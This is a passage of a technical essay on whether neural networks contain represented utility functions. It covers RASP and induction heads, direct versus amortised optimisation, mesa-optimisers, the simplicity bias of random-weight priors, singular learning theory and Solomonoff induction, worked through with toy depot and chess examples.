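For the depot's log, line 1 gives the list "nothing, Ada, Byrne, signed, full stop". At position 5, line 2 selects position 2, the only place where "previous" is "Ada". Line 3 returns "Byrne". If the log also had an Ada Lovell, line 2 would select both surnames and line 3 would mix them equally.

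Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, and showed that a program sets an upper limit on the layers and heads a transformer needs for the task. The induction program needs two layers because line 2 uses the result of line 1. *Transformer inductive biases and RASP*, a forum post, compares RASP's role for transformers to that of circuits for simple feedforward networks. This suggests RASP as one answer to the problem of finding a "reasonable" language for measuring simplicity. A function might be simple for a transformer if it has a short RASP program.

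Researchers can translate between programs and weights in both directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used an existing compiler to turn RASP programs into transformers, so researchers can write at least some functions directly into weights, as Ray wanted. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went from weights to programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrote a small trained transformer as an enormous program that computes almost the same thing. Then they deleted every part whose removal made little difference, and accepted the result if it matched the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

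This method often produced short, readable programs, including one for copying with an induction head, when the network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. It did not work for networks that failed on longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues suggest use more tangled mechanisms. All the networks were small and had learned formal tasks, so a large language model may contain far fewer functions that can be written out this way.

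### Searching for a move or naming one

An induction head is one small function within a network. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways a whole system can arrive at its answers, direct and amortised optimisation.

A direct optimiser works out the best option when the choice arises. In a situation *x* with available actions *A*(*x*), it picks

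*a*\* = the action *a* in *A*(*x*) with the highest *U*(*x*, *a*),

where *U* is the value of what the action leads to. An amortised optimiser does its optimising in advance. It starts with a dataset *D* of situations and good answers (*x*, *y*), and a network *f* with weights *φ*. Training looks for

*φ*\* = the weights *φ* with the lowest average of *L*(*y*, *f*_φ(*x*)) over *D*,

where *L* is the loss. When a new situation comes up, the system just outputs *f*_φ\*(*x*). "Amortised" is an accountant's word for spreading a cost. Training is expensive, but the network can then answer any number of questions cheaply.

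In chess, a program that searches is a direct optimiser. Suppose White can either take a pawn or castle. If White takes the pawn, one reply by Black leaves White with a 90 per cent chance of winning and another leaves 20 per cent. If White castles, the two replies leave 60 and 55 per cent. The program scores each move by Black's best reply, which gives 20 per cent for the capture and 55 per cent for castling, so it castles. An amortised player is a network trained on millions of positions and the moves strong players chose in them. It might take the pawn because strong players usually did so in similar positions.

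The search takes far more computation than the network. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining about 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. The network does the same modest amount of arithmetic for every position.

When the goal changes, the two players differ in the same way as the two depot machines. If White only needs a draw to win the tournament, someone can raise the value of a draw from 0.5 to 1 in the searching program, but the network needs new examples. Unlike the card of rules, though, the network can generalise to positions it has never seen.

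Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to need different safety work. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find an action unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on what it maximises. An amortised optimiser should mostly stay close to the behaviour in its training data, and more computing power only helps it match that data more closely. Its safety therefore also depends on the choice of data.

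A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objected that everything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, and that a network could learn to imitate superhuman solutions from a dataset of them. This seems right about capability, since a network trained on the best chess engine's moves might beat every human without searching. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is still useful for deciding where to look for a represented utility function, because a direct optimiser has to evaluate its options when it chooses and an amortised one does not.

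### Values that a network learns

Many systems fall between the two. In reinforcement learning, a network can learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Q-learning, a common method, produces a number for each available action, and the system usually takes the action with the highest number. This resembles direct optimisation, except that the system doesn't work out what each action will lead to. If a depot sorter has learned 0.9 for the fast chute and 0.6 for the slow one, and its input doesn't show wear, it will keep using the fast chute even after it starts crushing half the parcels, because the 0.9 summarises past rewards and changes only with more training.

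AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combines learned functions with a search. One network suggests moves worth considering. Another estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every line out to the end. Both networks are amortised, but the search compares options when choosing each move. Older chess programs such as Deep Blue also searched, but people wrote their evaluation functions by hand.

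The rules of Go determine who has won, but Millidge has argued that planners in the wider world would have no such rule and would have to learn their utility functions from data. He criticises the idea of a "wrapper mind", an agent with a planner built around a fixed utility function that no experience can change. Suppose a designer wants a wrapper mind to maximise the number of paperclips. If the function counts the paperclips the agent can see, the agent scores best by staring at paperclips, because its score falls whenever it looks away. If the function is instead computed from the agent's internal model of the world, the designer has to know in advance how that model will represent paperclips, and faces Demski's problem if the representation later changes.

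A learned utility function avoids having to specify all this by hand, but it makes mistakes. A planner tends to find them because it searches for the highest-scoring plan, which may be one that the function has scored wrongly. Millidge thinks this would make the agent act incoherently and limit how much harm it could do. One reader disagreed, arguing that an agent that maximises a broken utility function is still coherent but pursues a strange goal.

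The reader's point holds if the errors are systematic. If the sorter's evaluator gives 2 to any parcel with a smeared label and only 1 to one that is on time, the planner will smear labels every day. If the errors were so scattered that two nearly identical plans got unrelated values, the behaviour would look much more like what Millidge describes.

### Whether a trained mapping can contain a search

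Amortised training might itself produce a direct optimiser, since the best way to predict a good answer may be to work it out. Alignment researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that internally searches for outputs that score highly on some objective. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a reader's discussion of Millidge's post, remarks that a mesa-optimiser sounds almost exactly like a direct optimiser, and suggests treating direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum.

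In 2022 Millidge thought that powerful internal searches were hard to build in the networks of the time. Such a network produces each output in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers. The pass has a fixed length and can't loop back, whereas a tree search has to repeat many steps and follow different branches.

That is a good argument against a long search within one pass, since a model with 36 layers can do at most 36 layers' worth of sequential work, however hard the question is. But using a represented utility function doesn't require a long search. The depot sorter only has to compute and compare the expected utilities of two chutes. A few layers could do that, and a wide layer could evaluate several chutes in parallel. Transformers can also learn computations that resemble gradient descent in restricted mathematical problems, which is some evidence that a short optimisation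 process can fit within one pass.

Looped models relax the limit on repetition. The largest one that Kapl and colleagues trained for their main comparison runs 10 layers, then a block of 8 layers twice, then another 10 layers. Its 36 steps use only 28 distinct layers, so looping reduces the number of weights but doesn't make the pass longer than in an ordinary 36-layer model. Other looped designs can use more computation at run time by repeating the block more often.

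Written reasoning changes much more, because current reasoning models produce a long text before they answer, and each token they write becomes input for the next pass. After 1,000 tokens, a 36-layer model has done up to 36,000 layers' worth of work in sequence. It can also do the branching that a single pass lacks, for example by writing down three routes, estimating how well each would go, and returning to the first when the third fails. Millidge's claim is therefore still a reason to doubt that a single pass can search, but it is no longer much reason to doubt that a whole system can.

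Millidge allowed for this at the time. He wrote in his post that scratch-pads, where a model can store intermediate results, might let an optimiser form across several passes, and he described step-by-step prompting as a very basic kind of planning.

A model with room for a search may not carry one out. It could write text that looks like weighing options because its training data contained such text, while its answer depends on something else. One test is to change the estimate for one of the routes partway through the text and see whether the final choice changes accordingly. Researchers have looked for plans more directly inside agents trained on games, where the correct plan is easier to define.

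There is also some evidence of evaluation during internal reasoning. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, point to experiments with Coconut, a method in which a language model reasons through internal states instead of words. The probabilities the model assigns to possible next steps act like an implicit value function over a tree of reasoning paths.

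### Pursuing a goal without anticipating one's own choices

Karwowski and Douglas's paper is mainly about a way to get goal-directed behaviour out of an amortised model. We can train a model to predict what people do, then ask which action they most likely took, given that they later succeeded. The resulting policy tends towards the goal, but it has a flaw that better predictions would not remove.

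In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, both of which fork. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead slowly to the finish. A fast finish always earns the reward, a slow one earns it with probability ¾, and the chasm never does. The model has learned from runners who choose at random at every fork.

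Half of the runners who took the ridge succeeded, as did three quarters of those who took the forest. Bayes' theorem therefore gives the two paths weights of ½ and ¾, so the policy takes the ridge 40 per cent of the time and the forest 60 per cent. But the policy also conditions on success at the second fork. Nobody who fell into the chasm succeeded, so on the ridge the policy always avoids the chasm. It is therefore certain to earn the reward if it takes the ridge, which should have a weight of 1. The policy undervalues the ridge because it evaluates the first choice as if it would make the second at random.

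Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence. They measure it by how far a policy's choices are from the choices it would make if it took its own later behaviour into account. This is separate from whether a single utility function fits the choices, but it can mislead someone looking for one. The goal in the race is to earn the reward, but an observer who sees the runner favour the forest and assumes it plans well might conclude that it prefers a slow finish. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the observer would infer the wrong reward function because of a mistake about the planner.

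One remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and condition on success again. In the second round, every runner on the ridge takes the right branch, so the ridge's weight is 0.4 × 1 and the forest's is 0.6 × ¾. The chance of taking the ridge rises to 47 per cent. After *k* rounds, the ratio of ridge to forest is

½ : (¾)ᵏ.

The runner prefers the ridge from the third round and takes it about 90 per cent of the time after ten rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this process always converges on an optimal policy if the original model gives every action some probability. They also relate this process to making several attempts at run time and keeping the best one. Retraining does that selection once, in advance, so the search doesn't have to be repeated each time the model runs.

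The experiments use only toy environments, so it is unclear how much this flaw affects language models. But reinforcement learning trains language models on their own outputs, which should push them in the same direction as the runner. A model could get better at pursuing a goal this way without ever computing the value of an outcome when it makes a choice.

### When a subroutine evaluates outcomes

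AlphaGo's value network takes in a board position and returns the estimated chance of winning. A programmer could reasonably put it in the utils folder. It would work just as well in a program that comments on old games, where its output would rank positions but would not determine any move.

In AlphaGo, the search compares those numbers and favours moves that lead to high ones. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the chance of winning is the expected utility of the position. The network therefore performs a task in both programs, but it is part of a represented utility function only in AlphaGo. Both meanings of "utility function" can apply to the same circuit, depending on how the rest of the system uses its output.

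Finding weights in the parcel sorter that track how late each parcel will be is therefore not enough, because the sorter might use them only to print an estimated delivery time. Sabry and Belz found with induction heads that a circuit can be active without much depending on it. A researcher would have to change the lateness estimate for one chute and check that the sorter becomes more or less likely to use that chute, including in situations it was not trained on.

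To have a represented utility function, a network with random weights would need both a circuit that evaluates outcomes and connections that make its choices depend on the evaluation.

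## The neural network prior: which functions random weights produce

The parcel sorter's thousand random draws were an invented example, but researchers have drawn random weights for real networks small enough that the same function turns up many times. Their results concern functions from inputs to outputs, and any claim about utility functions in the prior has to start with such functions.

### From weights to functions

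Write θ for one complete setting of a network's weights, and f_θ for the function the network computes with that setting. The parameter-function map takes each θ to its f_θ. A function's prior probability is the share of settings that lead to it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] *p*(θ) dθ.

Here *p*(θ) is the distribution from which the designer draws the starting weights, often a bell curve centered on zero. The factor 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if the weights θ produce f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce f.

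With only two random weights, we can work out by hand which functions they produce. Suppose a buzzer at the depot has two inputs, "heavy" and "fragile", each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and sounds if the total is above zero. We draw both weights from the same bell curve centered on zero.

| Heavy weight | Fragile weight | Larger in size | Buzzer sounds for | Probability |
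|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | either | no parcel | 1/4 |
| positive | positive | either | any heavy or fragile parcel | 1/4 |
| positive | negative | heavy | every heavy parcel | 1/8 |
| positive | negative | fragile | heavy parcels that aren't fragile | 1/8 |
| negative | positive | fragile | every fragile parcel | 1/8 |
| negative | positive | heavy | fragile parcels that aren't heavy | 1/8 |

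With four kinds of parcel, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The buzzer can compute six of them, and two of those six together account for half the probability. A quarter of all possible buzzers never sound, even though nobody designed the buzzer to favour silence.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general version of this. For a single unit with *n* yes-or-no inputs, the number of input combinations that produce a yes can be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and each value has probability 2⁻ⁿ. To prove this, they fixed the sizes of the weights and varied their signs. All 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different count.

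With seven inputs, the function that always answers no therefore has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions answer yes exactly once, and their combined probability is also 1/128. Many more functions answer yes about half the time, but the combined probability for each count of yes answers is still only 1/128. So an individual lopsided function is usually much more probable than an individual balanced one. Lopsided functions also have short descriptions, because we can list the exceptions. In this simple case, the theorem alone implies a bias towards simple functions.

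### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

For larger networks, researchers use a more general formula, the simplicity-bias bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(f) + *b*).

The symbol ≲ means "at most, approximately". K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function. Nobody can compute that exactly, so researchers write the function's outputs as a string of zeros and ones and measure how well the string compresses. They usually use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as the string is read from start to finish. The string 010101… has very few, while a record of coin tosses has many. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. *a* sets how fast the upper bound on the probability falls as complexity rises, and *b* raises or lowers the bound for every function. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a function of complexity 10 has a probability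 of at most about one in a thousand, and a function of complexity 30 at most about one in a billion.

A toy computer illustrates where the exponent comes from. Suppose its memory holds 100 random bits, and it runs whatever program is at the front and ignores the rest. A 30-bit program leaves 70 bits free, so 2⁷⁰ settings of the memory run it. Each additional bit of program length halves that number, so a 40-bit program is run by 2⁶⁰ settings and is 1,024 times less probable.

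The formula gives only an upper bound on a function's probability. It implies that very complex functions are improbable, but simple functions can be very improbable too. For example, "heavy or fragile, but not both" is about as simple as the rules in the table, yet the buzzer's weights can't produce it.

Mingard and colleagues noted several other limits of the bound in 2019. Its rigorous proof covers only the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. The bound also works well with compression measures in small systems, but nobody fully understands why. It depends only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between designs. It also assumes that the map from weights to functions favours some outputs, and predicts that these will be simple. The theorem about single units is useful partly because it proves that such a bias exists.

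### Learning from half a table

Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so we can write any function of them as a table with 128 rows. Each row can contain a yes or a no, which makes 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If the training data give the correct answers for 64 rows, the other 64 could still contain anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the data perfectly.

An unbiased learner picks one of these functions at random. For any unseen row, exactly half of them contain yes, so on average the learner gets half the unseen rows right, as it would by tossing a coin. More training data doesn't help, because even after 127 rows, two functions remain, one with yes in the last row and one with no.

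Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit the data in the general case. With *n* inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already seen, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit, and the same number of them, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1), give each possible answer to any unseen input. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. A learner therefore needs some bias before it sees any data. It can't get that initial bias from earlier problems, because working out which function comes next is another learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

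Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the simplicity bias of networks with ten layers of 40 units, which are large enough to compute any of the 2¹²⁸ functions. The networks used tanh, an S-shaped curve that squashes every sum to between −1 and 1. With tanh, the strength of the bias depends on the spread of the random weights, so the researchers could vary the bias by changing the spread. They estimated the prior from 100 million random samples of the weights, using spreads from 1 to 8.

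They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts until each one fitted 64 rows, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made significantly fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. The unbiased learner was no better than chance. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly too.

The result at a spread of 8 is weak, even though that prior still strongly favours individual simple functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the prior's simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so each additional bit doubles their number. If each bit also halves the probability of an individual function, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of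 complexity. That is close to what happened at a spread of 1. If each bit instead divided the probability by only 1.5, functions with 50 more bits would together be (2 ÷ 1.5)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million, times as probable as the simpler ones.

Training didn't remove this difference. In an experiment with 100 training rows, Mingard and colleagues took 10,000 samples. Every solution they found had a complexity of about 70 or more when the spread was 8, and about 70 or less when it was 1.

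They also used Bayes' theorem to predict which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the rows has about a 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1 per cent, chance of fitting 64 randomly chosen training rows. For each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that complexity. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, across several targets and training set sizes.

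A larger spread also led to more errors on photographs and handwritten digits. Those networks were too big for the full Bayesian calculation, so this evidence is less direct. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the simplicity bias but not strengthen it much, so it remains unclear whether a stronger one would help. They expected that much of the progress in large language models comes from other biases.

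### How a network's design changes the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, deny that neural networks have a simplicity bias in general. They drew random weights for many designs, computed each network's output at regularly spaced inputs and measured the complexity of the result. One measure was how well the outputs compress. Another split the function into waves and checked whether it consisted mostly of slow or fast ones. A third did much the same with polynomials. The three measures agreed closely, and gave these results:

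| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width of the layers | Other activations, such as tanh or sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constants that units add to their sums | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying signals together |

An activation is a unit's nonlinear function. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The effect of one factor in the table can depend on another. Both depth and large weights greatly raised complexity in tanh networks, but ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size tested.

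This agrees with the tanh experiments above. One paper calls the bias "inbuilt" and the other denies that it is universal, but both descriptions fit a bias that is built into common designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers chose those designs because they worked on real data, which mostly contain simple patterns. They also built a network with no bias toward slow or fast waves. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

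A simplicity bias can also hurt generalization. In one task, networks had to add up a list of whole numbers and decide whether the total fell in the first part of a repeating cycle. A ReLU network learned the rule when the cycle was 10 numbers long. With cycles of 7 and 4, where the answer flips more often, it fitted the training data but failed on new lists. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations learned all three versions once the researchers scaled the networks' signals correctly. Others failed even then, so a suitable level of complexity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the rule.

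Another experiment gave networks a choice like the depot's between reading the postcode and looking at the colour of the border. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either was enough to predict the label. Networks with a low-complexity bias relied on the colour. Networks with a medium-complexity bias learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell when the bias was towards still higher complexity. So the prior may favour a function that fits the training data by using a feature the designer didn't intend.

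Teney and colleagues found the same effects in GPT-2, an early language model, before any training. They drew random weights, gave the model one random token, generated 100 more tokens from it, and repeated this 1,000 times. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the usual activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler.

### What gradient descent adds

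The prior would matter less if gradient descent itself strongly favored some functions over others. Teney and colleagues discuss an experiment that tested this without gradient descent, in which Chiang and colleagues found that random weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on test data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this result with a different loss formula, but not with their white-noise network. This suggests that the good results came from the network's design rather than from the loss or the search method.

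*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by some of the same researchers as the Boolean experiments, compares the two methods function by function. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. For a training set S, the researchers estimated two probabilities:

- P_B(f|S), the probability of f if we draw weights at random and keep only the draws that fit S. In the depot, this was 80 per cent for the letter rule.
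- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that a network trained with SGD ends up computing f once it fits S.

The two were strongly correlated across standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability under random sampling, and SGD mostly found those functions. The researchers concluded that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler and is not the main source of the bias.

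The match is only approximate, as theory suggests it should be. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would follow the equation for a Bayesian sampler if the random errors in its slope estimates were equally large in every direction and stayed the same throughout training. Real training generally doesn't meet these conditions. Settings such as the step size also change what a network learns, though the researchers treat such effects as second-order. But the difference between the letter rule and the border rule might be second-order too, even though learning the wrong one would send every blue southern label up the wrong chute.

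Gradient descent also tends to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their average pixel values matched those of another. Early in training, networks tended to assign the edited images to the second class, most strongly after about 500 steps. The effect faded later, as the networks became sensitive to more complicated patterns. Stopping training early may therefore produce a different function than continuing would, even with the same prior.

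A network's function can also change after it fits the training data. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a forum essay, describes a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It saw about 30 per cent of the possible pairs and quickly memorised them, but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly started getting the unseen pairs right. Researchers examined its weights and found that it had learned a general method, which represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. The memorised answers and the general method both fitted the training data. The Boolean experiments recorded each network's function when it first reached zero training error, so the same procedure would have recorded only the memorised answers here.

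### Why some functions fill more of the weight space

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more detailed account of why some functions have more probability than others. It measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a closer fit. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best available loss. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to

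ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. Each time we halve ε, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so a solution with a low λ keeps more of its volume.

For example, suppose one solution needs two weights to be exactly right, and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Another solution uses only the first weight, and its loss is *w*₁². If the second weight can be anything from −1 to 1, the weights with a loss below ε form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ is ½. The strip has about 13 times the area of the disc when ε is 0.01, and about 127 times when ε is 0.0001.

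The effective tolerance for error shrinks as training data accumulate, because small errors add up over many examples. With *n* examples, the volume of weight space around a solution that fits falls roughly as *n*^(−λ), where λ is smaller for solutions that leave more weights free to vary. If two solutions both fit the data perfectly, a Bayesian learner therefore increasingly favours the one with more free weights. Weights can be free because a unit is never active, or because changes to two weights cancel out.

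This closely resembles the toy computer with spare memory, but researchers disagree about whether λ is equivalent to Kolmogorov complexity. In *Proof idea*, a 2025 forum post, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that the two are "sort of" the same for networks that run repeatedly on their own output. A commenter who works on singular learning theory objected that a program's length usually enters the mathematics through a chosen prior, and that with continuous weights the effect of this prior soon becomes small compared with that of λ.

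Bushnaq replied that nobody needs to choose such a prior. Some layers of a transformer could simulate a computer, and the weights of other layers could store its program. A shorter program would leave more storage free, so uniformly random weights would favour it. The commenter accepted this but noted that it gives only an upper limit on λ. A network might compute the function more easily without simulating a computer, and then λ would be lower than the limit based on the program's length. Bushnaq agreed that his original wording had been misleading.

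Even an exact relation would describe Bayesian learning, not necessarily SGD. Bushnaq notes that a Bayesian learner can solve some problems that SGD can't, such as finding which of many inputs determine whether a total is odd or even.

### Proposed links to Solomonoff induction

Bushnaq's larger aim was to connect deep learning with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This method treats every possible computer program as a predictor, gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of about 2^(−*L*), and averages the programs' predictions by weight. Programs that predict well gain weight as data come in.

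Ebtekar and colleagues explain why this works. The mixture assigns any sequence of data at least the probability that any one of its programs assigns it, multiplied by that program's weight. The mixture's total loss in bits can therefore exceed that program's loss by at most log₂(1/weight), which is 20 bits for a program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, however long the sequence. But no computer can run the full method, because it would have to know which programs eventually stop producing output.

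The choice of language is a problem here, as it was for Armstrong and Mindermann, because any prior is a simplicity bias in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning all the information the learner already has access to. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from that vantage point only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains additional information about the data. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

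These theorems are about an ideal predictor. For actual networks, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a narrow network can compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. A narrow network is a bit like a short program because it can encode a small circuit. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general and whether practical training methods preserve it.

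Bushnaq's argument is a six-step proof sketch. He believed some steps were close to textbook results, but the step that treats a transformer as a computer with limited memory and running time needed a new construction. He later reported rough proofs of most parts. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online dialogue, he says that fitting a big function to data "maybe, sorta, kind of" approximates Solomonoff induction. *Deep learning as program synthesis* also presents its main claim as a hypothesis, namely that networks search for simple programs.

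One objection is that training adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, whereas Solomonoff induction compares programs of every length. Bushnaq's limits on memory and running time partly answer this for transformers that run repeatedly. For a network that runs once, he expects λ to depend on the size of a circuit instead of the length of a program. A function that a short loop can compute might need a very large circuit, so these two kinds of simplicity can favour different functions. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly bring up Solomonoff induction as a possible part of the explanation for deep learning. Ebtekar and colleagues count him among those who dispute that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard" for induction.

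### The pretrained model as a second prior

For a new task, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, such as a language model that has learned to predict text, instead of starting from random weights. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset. The pretrained weights are the starting point, so they affect which functions fine-tuning is likely to find. In this sense the pretrained model is a second prior, and it contains far more information than the prior from random weights.

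Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of a vantage point helps explain how the length of a description depends on what is already known. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, we might have to send the whole play, but if they have memorised it we only need to send the title. Similarly, a function that needs a very long description for a network with random weights may need only a short one for a model that has already learned most of the function's parts. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore suggest including the pretrained weights in the vantage point when studying what a pretrained model learns next.

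As an invented example, suppose that sorting by the colour of the border takes 20 bits to specify in a random network, and sorting by the first letter of the postcode takes 200 because the network has to learn to recognise letters. If both rules fit the training labels and each bit halves a rule's probability, the colour rule is 2¹⁸⁰ times as likely as the letter rule. In a model that has already learned to read addresses, the letter rule might take only 8 bits and the colour rule 10, making the letter rule 4 times as likely. Pretraining could therefore reverse the choice without any change to the depot's own data.

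The second prior is harder to define than the first. Random weights come from a known distribution, but a developer normally has only one set of pretrained weights. To get probabilities from it, we have to introduce randomness, for example by adding noise to the weights or by fine-tuning many copies on the same examples in different orders, and the results may depend on the method we choose. We also can't count how often each function appears, as in the Boolean experiments, because a language model has so many possible inputs that two random draws would almost never compute exactly the same function.

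The prior over functions at random weights still matters when a model is pretrained. Many functions fit any set of pretraining data, and the No Free Lunch counting argument applies to them too, so the network's design and the training method still affect which one the model learns. But a function that is extremely improbable at random weights can still be easy to reach by fine-tuning, if pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to compute that function.

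## How a prior over functions becomes a prior over utility functions

To turn the prior over functions into a prior over utility functions, we have to divide each function's probability among the utility functions that might describe it. This requires two assumptions unrelated to neural networks.

### A choice model and a weighting

If P(f) is the prior probability of a function f, the probability of a utility function *u* is

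P(*u*) = Σ P(f) P(*u*|f),

where the sum runs over all functions. P(*u*|f) is the share of f's probability that goes to *u*. Bayes' theorem gives it as

P(*u*|f) ∝ P(f|*u*) *w*(*u*),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results for each f until they add up to 1. P(f|*u*) is a choice model, the probability that a system with utility function *u* would behave as f does. *w*(*u*) is the weight we give to *u* before looking at any behaviour. Drawing random weights tells us P(f) and nothing about the other two terms.

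The depot's two southern chutes show how much depends on these terms. The fast chute's expected utility is again 0.9, and the slow chute's is *v*, the value of a late parcel, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that 70 per cent of random networks use the fast chute and 30 per cent use the slow one. If a network always picks the chute with the higher expected utility, *v* is below 0.9 for those that use the fast chute and above 0.9 for those that use the slow one. The probability that *v* is above 0.9 is therefore 30 per cent for any sensible weighting.

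The probability that *v* is above 0.6 depends on the weighting. If we treat all values of *v* as equally plausible, a third of the range below 0.9 lies above 0.6, so the probability is 0.7 × ⅓ + 0.3, or 53 per cent. If we make the weight proportional to *v*, the same networks give 69 per cent. The choice model has an even larger effect. With Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, which always picks the option with the lowest expected utility, the probability that *v* is above 0.9 rises from 30 to 70 per cent.

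Under a strict choice model, some functions fit no utility function. P(f|*u*) is then zero for every *u*, so we can't rescale these values into a probability distribution over utility functions. We can either use a choice model that allows mistakes or set aside the prior probability of these functions for systems without a utility function.

### Choosing from every pair

Suppose a network chooses between two options at a time, and their order doesn't affect its choice. With options A, B and C there are three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a strict ranking. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In general, *n* options have *n*! strict rankings and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of patterns that fit a ranking is *n*!/2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2), which falls quickly as *n* grows.

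| Options | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Strict rankings | Share that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

If all patterns were equally probable, a random network with ten options would almost never have a utility function in the strict sense. But a more lenient choice model might assume that a system with a ranking gets each pair wrong 10 per cent of the time. The cycle above agrees with three of the six rankings on two pairs, so each of those three would produce it with probability 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081. It agrees with the other three on only one pair, so each of them would produce it with probability 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. If we start by weighting the rankings equally, then given the cycle, the first three have a probability of 30 per cent each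 and the others about 3 per cent each. So a network that has no preferences under the strict model has three fairly likely sets of preferences under the lenient one.

These counts are only a baseline, because the prior over functions is far from uniform and favors simple functions. It takes about 22 bits to specify a ranking of ten options and 45 bits to specify an arbitrary pattern of choices among them, so a simplicity bias could make rankings much more common than one in ten million. But it need not, because some very short rules produce cycles, such as "each of five options beats the next two clockwise".

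### One score for each option, or one look at both

The network's architecture can override the counts completely. Suppose the network scores A and B separately, using the same function, and picks the option with the higher score. Its choices then always fit a ranking, apart from ties, whatever its weights are.

The rankings a network can have also depend on its design. For example, the buzzer from the depot has one random weight for "heavy" and one for "fragile", and we can score each parcel by adding the weights that apply to it. The four kinds of parcel have 24 possible strict rankings, but the signs of the two weights, and which weight has the larger absolute value, allow only eight of these, each with probability 1/8. The other 16 have probability zero. For instance, no setting of the weights puts plain parcels first and parcels that are both heavy and fragile second. For this two-weight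 network, we can therefore say directly which utility functions are in the prior.

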